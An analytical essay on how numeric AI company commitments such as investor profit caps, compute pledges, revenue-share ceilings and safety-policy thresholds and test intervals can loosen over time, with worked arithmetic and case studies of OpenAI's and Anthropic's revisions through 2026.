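# Designing numeric AI company commitments that hold when their parameters can be changed

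## The parts of a numeric commitment and the ways it can loosen

A numeric commitment is a promise whose content depends on a stated number, such as a ceiling, a floor, a threshold or an interval. Companies that build advanced AI have made many. OpenAI promised to cap what its investors could earn and, later, to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Other companies have set the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards, or the maximum time between tests.

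Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies revise them unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in a review of AI governance arrangements. Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to rely on some of them. Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories for a changelog.

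A numeric commitment can become weaker even if its wording stays the same. Explaining how requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from an invented pledge.

### One pledge, taken apart

Suppose a company publishes this:

> From 2027 we will spend at least $100 million a year on safety research. The figure will rise by 5 percent a year from its 2027 level. Safety research means work whose main purpose is to find or reduce dangerous behavior in AI models. If we fall short in any year, we will pay the difference to outside researchers. Our board will review the figure in 2030 and may amend it by majority vote.

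The quantity counted is annual spending on safety research. The number is $100 million, which is a floor because the company promises to spend at least that much. A promise to spend, earn or emit no more than some amount would be a ceiling. The base is the quantity or date from which the number is measured, here the 2027 level. When a company promises a share, the base is the total it is taken from, so a promise of 10 percent of the current year's budget soon becomes very different from a promise of 10 percent of the 2027 budget.

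The 5 percent rise is an escalator, a clause that changes the number automatically over time. If the company had tied the figure to a published measure such as a price index instead, that would be indexation. The definitions settle what counts as "safety research" and, less obviously, what counts as "spend", which might or might not include the cost of chips the company already owns. A shortfall is the trigger, the event that creates a further duty. The review date is 2030, and the board has the power to amend the pledge. A parameter is any of these parts that someone can adjust and that affects how strict the pledge is.

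People who write rent and wage contracts have worked with the same parts for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* advises them to define the base payment, the exact index, the reference period, the formula and how often to adjust the payment. It also advises them to consider a cap or floor on each change and to plan for revisions to the index itself. It gives this advice because people leave these things out. The bureau publishes thousands of consumer price indexes every month, so a lease that mentions only "the Consumer Price Index" invites a dispute, as *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* (Crawford and Stewart, 2012) points out. Unlike the invented pledge, whose number the company's board can change alone, a lease lets the tenant refuse a new number.

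### Effective value

The effective value of a number is the number restated in the units of its purpose. The purpose of the $100 million is to get research done, so the useful unit is research at 2027 costs. If the number starts at N and grows at rate g a year, while the thing it is measured against grows at rate b a year, then after t years

effective value = N × ((1 + g) / (1 + b))^t

Suppose the cost of a given piece of safety research rises 30 percent a year (b = 0.30). The table shows how much research the pledge funds under three escalators, in millions of dollars at 2027 costs.

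| Year | No escalator | 5 percent a year | 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 100 |
| 2029 | 59.2 | 65.2 | 100 |
| 2030 | 45.5 | 52.7 | 100 |
| 2031 | 35.0 | 42.6 | 100 |
| 2032 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 100 |

With the 5 percent escalator, the company spends $128 million in 2032 and meets its commitment, but buys about a third of the research it bought at the start. The commitment loses nearly half of its value by 2030, before the board's first review. To buy the original amount of research in 2032, the company would have to spend $371 million that year.

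A floor loosens when its effective value falls, because the promisor has less to do, while a ceiling loosens when its effective value rises. Suppose a $100 million ceiling on payments to investors has an escalator of 20 percent a year while prices rise 3 percent a year. After five years the ceiling is $249 million, or about $215 million in the original year's dollars, which is more than twice the original limit.

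American law has examples of both. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), a study of fixed rules in US courts, describes a $200 tax that Congress imposed in 1934 on weapons such as machine guns. The tax set a floor on what a buyer had to pay. It was worth more than $4,000 in 2023 dollars when it was new, but inflation has since removed about 95 percent of that value, so the barrier has almost gone. In 1864, Congress set a $10 ceiling on what a lawyer could charge a veteran for a benefits claim, to protect veterans from overcharging. Inflation reduced the ceiling's value by a similar proportion, which made it stricter, until veterans could hardly hire a lawyer.

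The answer depends heavily on b, and 30 percent is a mild assumption for AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute (the processing power used to build and run AI models) grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those figures measure the companies' scale, not the price of a unit of research, so they are the right comparison only if the pledge is meant to keep safety work in proportion to the rest of the company's work. Measured that way, a flat $100 million would have fallen from 23 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 ($433 million) to about a quarter of one percent of the annual rate of nearly $40 billion it reached in the third quarter of 2026.

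### Five routes to a looser promise

An escalator loosens a commitment if it raises a ceiling too fast or a floor too slowly. This happens without anyone editing the commitment, on a schedule that everyone could read from the first day.

A promisor can also loosen a commitment by freezing its base or moving it. If the base is frozen, or the commitment is a plain number with no escalator, the text stays the same but its effect changes as the world grows. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, call this policy drift, which they define as a substantial change in a rule's effects without any change in the rule or its interpretation. They add that those who benefit only have to block an update, which is usually easier than passing a new rule and much harder for outsiders to see. Moving the base requires an edit, though sometimes a small one. Google DeepMind's threshold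 for models that speed up AI research once measured the acceleration from "2020–2024 rates" and gave twofold as an example. Zhu found that the revised wording has only "historical rates" and no figure, though the company's announcement said its capability levels had been "sharpened".

Redefinition changes what a commitment's terms cover. The company in the example could count filtering spam out of its chatbot as "safety research" without changing the wording of its $100 million commitment. Something similar happened to British public-sector pensions. The law tied them to "the general level of prices", according to a case summary from the Judiciary of England and Wales, and the government had long measured that level with the retail price index. From April 2011 it used the consumer price index instead, whose averaging method assumes that shoppers switch to whatever has risen less in price.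 Trade unions sued and lost when the Court of Appeal held in 2012 that the statute left the choice of method to the minister, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The promisor can also openly replace the number (a reset) or suspend it (a waiver). A reset leaves the rest of the commitment's wording unchanged, and a waiver can leave the number unchanged too. Some resets are planned. Britain's RPI-X price caps, which limited a utility's price rises to retail inflation minus a set percentage, had scheduled reviews. Other resets become habitual, as with the US debt limit, a statutory ceiling on federal borrowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2023) counts 62 measures that adjusted or suspended the limit. The U.S. Treasury counts at least 78 occasions since 1960 on which Congress raised the limit, extended it or revised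 its definition.

If a company deletes a commitment, anyone who kept the old version can see that it is gone, but a commitment can also lapse because nobody mentions it again. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked up 1,041 firms with emissions targets for 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets, and for another 320, almost a third of all the firms, they could find no outcome. Some of those 320 may have met their targets, but outsiders can't tell.

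A commitment can loosen without any change to its text through a generous escalator, a frozen base, a reinterpreted term or, in some cases, a waiver. Moving the base, rewriting a definition, resetting a parameter or deleting one does change the text. Parameter drift is the gradual loosening of a commitment through changes to its parameters while it formally stays in force. Unlike in policy drift, somebody changes something, and a careful reader could in principle catch the change by comparing two versions.

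Few readers would notice a commitment loosening from what companies tell them. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive safety frameworks and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Where companies published an account of the revision, they did not identify 30 percent of material changes even in general terms, and for another 34 percent they named only the commitment or its general class. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but the figures shifted by only a few points when two other models were given a sample. Most of these commitments are also not numeric. The list of dimensions is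 still useful for those that are, because a $100 million floor becomes much weaker if "will" changes to "may", even if the number stays the same.

### Why a sincere promisor later wants out

A company can loosen a numeric commitment without acting in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a planner with good intentions, full information and unchanged goals will often want to abandon the plan that was best at the outset. Economists call this time inconsistency.

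One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed that, they would stay away. But everyone can see that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible policy. So people build, and the government pays for the dams, without anyone having acted foolishly or lied.

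The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) reduces the argument to two periods. In the first, people make decisions based on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, the government can no longer influence those decisions. Influencing them was one reason for the original plan, so the government's best choice is now generally a different one.

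The invented pledge has the same structure. In 2027 it helps the company hire researchers who care about safety, and perhaps persuades a legislator that a statute can wait. By 2030 the researchers have joined and the legislator has moved on, while the pledge costs $116 million a year that other projects could use. A board that honestly asks what is best from that point on will tend to favor a lower number. Competition adds to the pressure because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes, safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut.

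Evidence from climate targets suggests that reputation may give companies only a weak reason to keep their commitments, even though breaking one could make people less likely to believe the next. Lu and colleagues found that the media and environmental rating agencies responded well to new targets, but they detected no significant stock market reaction or harm to environmental scores when firms missed their 2020 targets. The press covered three of the 88 failures. If AI pledges work similarly, companies get most of the reward for a pledge when they announce it.

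Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow simple rules, so that any departure is obvious. They also concluded that changing a rule should be slow and difficult "in all but emergency situations". That exception is important because some changes to a number are improvements.

### Telling drift from correction

Companies set these numbers early, for a technology that changes quickly, so some will be wrong. Three questions help distinguish a justified correction from drift, whether the commitment loosened through an edit or through neglect.

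A promisor who could have foreseen a change in circumstances when choosing the number, but made no provision for it, has a weak claim to relief later. Rising costs were foreseeable, because inflation and growth are among the easier things to anticipate. *Litigating Policy Drift* suggests that this makes it more reasonable to suspect intent when someone writes a fixed number into a rule.

A change that saves the promisor money deserves more suspicion than one that leaves it worse off. But a change that benefits the promisor may still be justified, because correcting a number that was too strict by mistake always works in the promisor's favor.

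The most important question is whether the commitment still serves its purpose as well as it did before. Strictness is a poor measure of this, as the $10 lawyer's fee shows. Suppose a new technique lets the company run the same safety experiments for half the money, and the company lowers its floor from $100 million to $60 million and publishes the comparison. This is a correction if few people foresaw the technique and the research continues in full, even though the number falls and the company benefits. If the company instead leaves the floor at $100 million for five years while costs rise 30 percent a year, that is drift, even though the company hasn't edited the commitment.

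In real cases, one part of the test can be clear while another is disputed. The British government changed the pensions index partly to reduce the deficit, as the Law Gazette's *Retirement pension* records, so it is clear who gained. But the two sides disagreed in good faith about whether the new index measured "the general level of prices" as well as the old one did. *Litigating Policy Drift* goes further and holds that there is no neutral standard for updating a rule, and that opposing sides disagree about whether the same rule is firm or outdated.

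That warning is fair, and it matters most when nobody wrote down the commitment's purpose. Someone judging the invented pledge would have to guess whether the $100 million was meant to fund a fixed amount of research or to keep pace with the company. If the company grows fast, the same change can be acceptable under one reading and unacceptable under the other. The judge also needs a record of what changed and why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends change logs with reasons, so that outsiders can tell revisions that reflect learning from those that weaken a commitment. Reasons alone are not enough, because a company can explain a revision at length without saying which commitments it loosened.

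## OpenAI's profit cap and its 20 percent compute pledge

OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and made its compute pledge in 2023. It reportedly added a clause in 2023 to raise the cap over time, then removed the cap in 2025. In 2024, OpenAI said it still stood by the compute pledge, but it was describing the pledge's purpose more broadly by that year, and the pledge covered only a fifth of the compute the company had in July 2023.

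### The cap from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and OpenAI (2019) argued that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any return above that belonged to the nonprofit.

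The 100x cap did not apply to every investor. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Microsoft, which became OpenAI's most important backer, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the 100x cap did not automatically apply to it. In 2021 chief executive Sam Altman said the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. Because these multiples were set in private agreements, outsiders could not easily add up how much investors could take before the nonprofit received any excess.

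Critics thought 100 too generous from the start. An investor with $10 million in the company would have to make $1 billion before the cap had any effect, TechCrunch pointed out in 2019, and a multiple of 10 or 20 might have met many of the same goals. OpenAI's justification was that early investors were taking a large risk, and that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe them. Success meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If the forecast was right, even a high ceiling would leave most of the money to the nonprofit. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer described the aim as making sure investors "couldn't make infinite profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). (The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict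 sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* records, in a dispute that covered much more than the cap.)

OpenAI kept the power to change the arrangement, warning in the 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". When investors' interests conflicted with the mission, only board members without a financial stake could vote. That was a real safeguard, but OpenAI announced no limit on how far updates could go and no duty to publish them.

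In 2023 The Economist and The Information reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year, starting in 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change, and it is unclear whether it covered every investor's cap or only the 100x cap. In 2019 the company had told the public to expect lower multiples for new investors, but the reported change would raise existing multiples.

### What 20 percent a year does to a ceiling

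If the increases compound, the cap after t years is 100 × 1.2^t. "20 percent a year" could also mean adding 20 percent of the original 100 each year, which gives a much lower cap over time. The table shows both readings, and the compounding cap adjusted for an assumed 3 percent annual inflation.

| Years of increases | Compounding cap | Compounding cap after inflation | Cap with 20 added each year |
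|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | 100x | 100x |
| 5 | 249x | 215x | 200x |
| 10 | 619x | 461x | 300x |
| 20 | 3,834x | 2,123x | 500x |

If the cap's increases compound, as they are usually interpreted to, $10 million invested in the first round could earn $38 billion after twenty years of increases, instead of $1 billion. Inflation explains only a small part of the rise.

The larger effect concerns whether anyone would ever reach the ceiling. Suppose an investor's total return stands at m times the original investment when the increases begin, and grows at a rate r each year. After t years the investor has used up this fraction of the cap:

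(m / 100) × ((1 + r) / 1.2)^t

If m is below 100 and r is 20 percent or less, the fraction starts below one and never rises. An investor whose return is 50 times the original investment and grows 20 percent a year stays at half the cap, so the nonprofit never receives any excess from that investment. With a fixed cap of 100, the same investor would reach the cap in just under four years. Returns that grow faster than 20 percent a year do eventually reach the rising cap, but at 30 percent the investor needs almost nine years, compared with less than three under the fixed cap.

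There is a reasonable argument for some escalator. A fixed multiple puts patient investors at a disadvantage, because a return of 100 times is 58 percent a year over ten years but less than 17 percent a year over thirty. They may therefore prefer early profits, which is an odd incentive to give a company that says its mission comes first. But this argument supports a rate close to what investors need as compensation for waiting. If the cap rose by 20 percent a year, it would limit only those whose investments kept growing faster than that.

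### What the nonprofit received in 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the structure it had designed five years earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that the unusual structure was making it harder to raise more money. The company planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public mission as well as investors' returns. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. According to The Information, it also said it would remove the caps on returns, which made a public listing possible again.

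The company completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of these shareholders now own ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

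The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that mark. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but does not give the number of shares, so outsiders can't value the warrant. The required growth is about 16.6 percent a year. A share price rising 20 percent a year would trigger the warrant, since it would be up more than fifteenfold after 15 years, but the same growth would never have carried an investor from below the escalating cap to the cap.

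Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let K be the total that all capped investors and employees could take under the old structure, and V the total value available to everyone. In a simplified version of that structure, the nonprofit would have received nothing until V exceeded K, and V − K after that. It now receives 0.26 × V. The old terms are better for the nonprofit only when V is more than about 1.35 times K. Above that point, the nonprofit would have received all of each additional dollar, and it now receives 26 cents. This comparison leaves out the warrant, later dilution and any share the nonprofit may have had below the caps.

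So the Foundation gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of what it would have received in extreme ones, which were the reason for having a cap. If K was due to grow by 20 percent a year, as reported, the nonprofit's claim on the excess was already worth much less in 2025 than it would have been under the 2019 terms. Loosening the cap earlier would therefore have made it cheaper to remove later.

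OpenAI justified the change partly by its need for capital. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reportedly made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). By June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. OpenAI also argued that conventional stock ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would now have major resources before AGI arrives, whereas under the old structure it would have had to wait for returns to exceed the cap. The company also said that independent financial advisers had advised the board, and that it had spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general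 of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states.

Altman gave a further reason in May 2025, writing that the capped structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Circumstances may have changed in this way, but that does not fully explain why the caps were removed. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would rarely have limited anyone's returns, and investors would have had little reason to want them gone unless they saw some chance of reaching them.

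Critics objected that the public had lost its claim on the largest gains, though some of them saw merit in a trade. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, argued that the old structure made OpenAI less attractive to investors, so it had to give away more of the company for the same money. He wrote that distributing profits normally could be "a fair compromise" if OpenAI did it fairly. That condition is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met it without knowing the individual caps and the size of the warrant.

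### Twenty percent of what

OpenAI made its compute pledge on July 5, 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out within four years how to keep control of AI systems much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "secured to date". It fixes the base at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so nothing secured afterwards counts. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and a 2024 letter from five senators questioning the company referred to 20 percent of "its computing resources". Both versions suggest that the amount pledged would grow with the company. Even the correct reading is ambiguous, because "secured"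 might cover only chips already running or also chips on order, which would make the base considerably larger.

It was just as unclear how the compute would be spread over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

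These readings give very different results once OpenAI grows. Suppose, for illustration, that its total compute triples every July. This rate matches Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the company's compute spending, though spending and computing power are not the same thing. The table shows the pledged compute as a share of OpenAI's total compute.

| Period | Total compute (July 2023 = 1) | If 20% of the base each year | If 5% of the base each year |
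|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Second year | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third year | 9 | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| Fourth year | 27 | 0.74% | 0.19% |
| From July 2027 | 81 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

After four years, a fifth of the 2023 stock is about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's total compute. Over the whole four years, the pledge amounts to 2 percent of the company's compute on the more generous reading and 0.5 percent on the less generous one. Growth also gives OpenAI a reason to delay, because the same quantity becomes a smaller share of its compute each year. If the pledge means a single quantity, equal to a fifth of the 2023 stock running for one year, supplying it all in the first year takes 20 percent of that year's compute, while supplying it all in the fourth takes 0.74 percent.

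A fixed base has advantages. OpenAI knew how much compute it had secured, and a fixed quantity doesn't depend on forecasts or shrink if the company does badly. A fifth of the existing stock was also a large amount for this kind of research in 2023. But a percentage sounds like a promise of a continuing share of the company's compute, and in a company growing this fast that share was bound to fall sharply.

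### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

According to these sources, the team got a far smaller allocation in the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and OpenAI then rehired him. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did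 not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The company promised the compute to a problem, not to a team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The pledge's four-year period also runs until July 2027. If OpenAI was free to leave most of the compute to the final year, nobody could show a breach before then.

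OpenAI then described the pledge differently. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered the senators on July 31, 2024, and Altman posted about the pledge the next day. NDTV (2024) reported both statements.

| Version | Share | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20 percent | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20 percent | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | AI safety across the company |
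| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20 percent | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety across the company |

The change of purpose weakens the pledge most. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. Under the 2024 descriptions those efforts could count toward the 20 percent, so OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with compute it would have used anyway. Kwon wrote that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety work throughout OpenAI. Altman's wording could also make the pledge much larger than the original, because 20 percent of "the computing resources" could mean 20 percent of all current compute. But he introduced it with "as we said last july", which presents it as the same pledge.

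There was a case for spreading the compute more widely. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing of the models the company was building, with less emphasis on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. If testing does more for safety, reserving compute for one research agenda would waste it. To show that the change was a deliberate correction and not gradual neglect of the pledge, OpenAI would need to publish the size of the 2023 base, the compute used since, and the work it counted. Altman has said more recently that "a lot of compute" has moved to alignment research and new monitoring systems, in remarks that the newsletter thezvi reproduced in August 2026, but he gave no percentage.

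### A ceiling on payments to Microsoft

In April 2026 OpenAI gained a cap on the total revenue share it pays Microsoft. The rate is 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but "subject to a total cap".

Microsoft's announcement confirms the cap but gives no amount. The reported figure of $38 billion comes from The Information, which relied on one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify it (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI to cap Microsoft revenue sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*).

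If the $38 billion figure and the 20 percent rate are right and all the payments count toward the cap, OpenAI reaches it after $190 billion of revenue and then owes nothing more. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimated saving of $97 billion through 2030. This implies that without the cap OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion. The cap removes more than two thirds of those expected payments and lowers the effective rate over the period from 20 percent to under 6 percent, without changing the percentage in the contract.

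Unlike the readers of the compute pledge, Microsoft had to agree to this change. It also benefited from the deal, because it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to determine what the two companies owe each other. This removes a source of dispute, and a fixed sum and an end date leave much less to interpret. The $38 billion ceiling hardly needs indexing to inflation over so short a period, because four years of 3 percent inflation would reduce its value by only about 11 percent.

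The profit cap was also a term in signed agreements, so a contract alone does not explain the difference. The investors stood to gain from a higher cap and OpenAI wanted their money, so only the nonprofit had a financial reason to object. But the nonprofit's board also controlled the company seeking the investment. Raising the ceiling on the revenue share would cost OpenAI money, while lowering it would cost Microsoft. Either company can refuse a change that would cost it money, and can sue if the other ignores the agreed sum.

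## How thresholds and intervals changed in company safety policies

An AI company chooses the capability thresholds and test intervals in its safety policy, applies them and amends them. Nobody outside the company can refuse changes to the policy, whereas Microsoft can refuse changes to its agreement with OpenAI.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has kept a detailed public record of its amendments. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions up to July 2026. The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2.

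### Anthropic's numbers from 2023 to 2026

| Parameter | Before | After | Changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or 3 months | Fourfold growth, or 6 months | October 2024 (v2.0) | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
| Safety buffer | 6x | No figure | October 2024 (v2.0) | The science of testing is too immature |
| Elicitation budget | 1 percent of compute | No figure; match the effort of likely adversaries | October 2024 (v2.0) | Specific methods go out of date |
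| Autonomous replication | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing and preparation | October 2024 (v2.0) | The original level did not warrant ASL-3 |
| Insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security | Highly sophisticated, state-compromised ones | All sophisticated or state-compromised ones | May 2025 (v2.2) | Few employees could steal a model |
| Pause | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals | February 2026 (v3.0) | One company cannot contain the risk alone |
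| Readers of unredacted risk reports | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees | July 2026 (v3.4) | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The buffer was a margin for growth, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous capability. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, which is necessary because a careless test makes a model look safer than it is.

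Anthropic made the October 2024 changes after reviewing its first year under the policy. In its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

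Anthropic loosened several requirements that it had just failed to meet in full. Outsiders know this only because the company told them, which counts in its favor. But a three-day delay, about 3 percent of the three-month testing interval, doesn't justify doubling that interval to six months. The case for the change therefore depends on Anthropic's other argument, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

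A longer interval between tests matters more when models improve faster. Anthropic has used an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. If capability improves at that rate, it advances by the equivalent of a 1.7-fold increase in three months and a threefold increase in six. If the pace doubles, annual growth is 81-fold, and six months between tests allows a ninefold increase. Unlike a fixed interval, the rule that required a test after every fourfold increase shortens the time between tests as progress speeds up, from almost eight months at the slower pace to less than four at the faster one.

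Version 3.4 no longer has this testing schedule. It requires a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted time to be thorough, but Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier now seemed long. If progress doubles in speed, as much changes in 30 days as used to change in 60.

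The insider exclusion narrowed the standard eight days before Anthropic first applied it. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22. It called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) was likelier than theft to lead to this. That is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when the expense of protecting against insiders was still far off.

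Anthropic's rule on unredacted reports now sets a fixed minimum of 200 readers, which will weaken as the company grows. That would be 5 percent of a staff of 4,000 but 2 percent of a staff of 10,000. All regular-clearance staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. But Anthropic relies on people who see the full report to object if the public version omits something important, and a smaller share of the staff can now make that check.

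### Additions and mixed changes

Some revisions made Anthropic's policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Since version 3.4 Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in a public report.

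METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, externally reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic was running such reviews as pilots at the time. Its policy now requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

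Other revisions moved two parameters in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set its higher weapons threshold at AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but harder to reach by requiring that the AI be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The net effect depends on which condition a model would meet last. Anthropic protected one part of the new wording well against a shifting baseline by comparing what a team could do with the model to what the team could do with the best models of 2023.

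Anthropic has also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, and preserves the original wording and target date so that anyone can compare the result with the goal.

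Safety policies need clear wording as much as a public archive. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company missed a required analysis when it gave outsiders access to its Mythos model, and that the dispute is partly about what counts as public deployment. Its author thinks the lapse matters little for the largest risks, except as a sign that Anthropic may struggle to follow a checklist. Anthropic revised the rule on such analyses in version 3.3 of its policy.

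### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any other threshold. If models improve their successors, other dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a high threshold. The timing is suspicious, although the lower threshold had already lost some of its purpose. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that the model's misalignment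 risks were under control, and it had already promised risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 set the remaining threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", so progress was measured against a fixed historical period.

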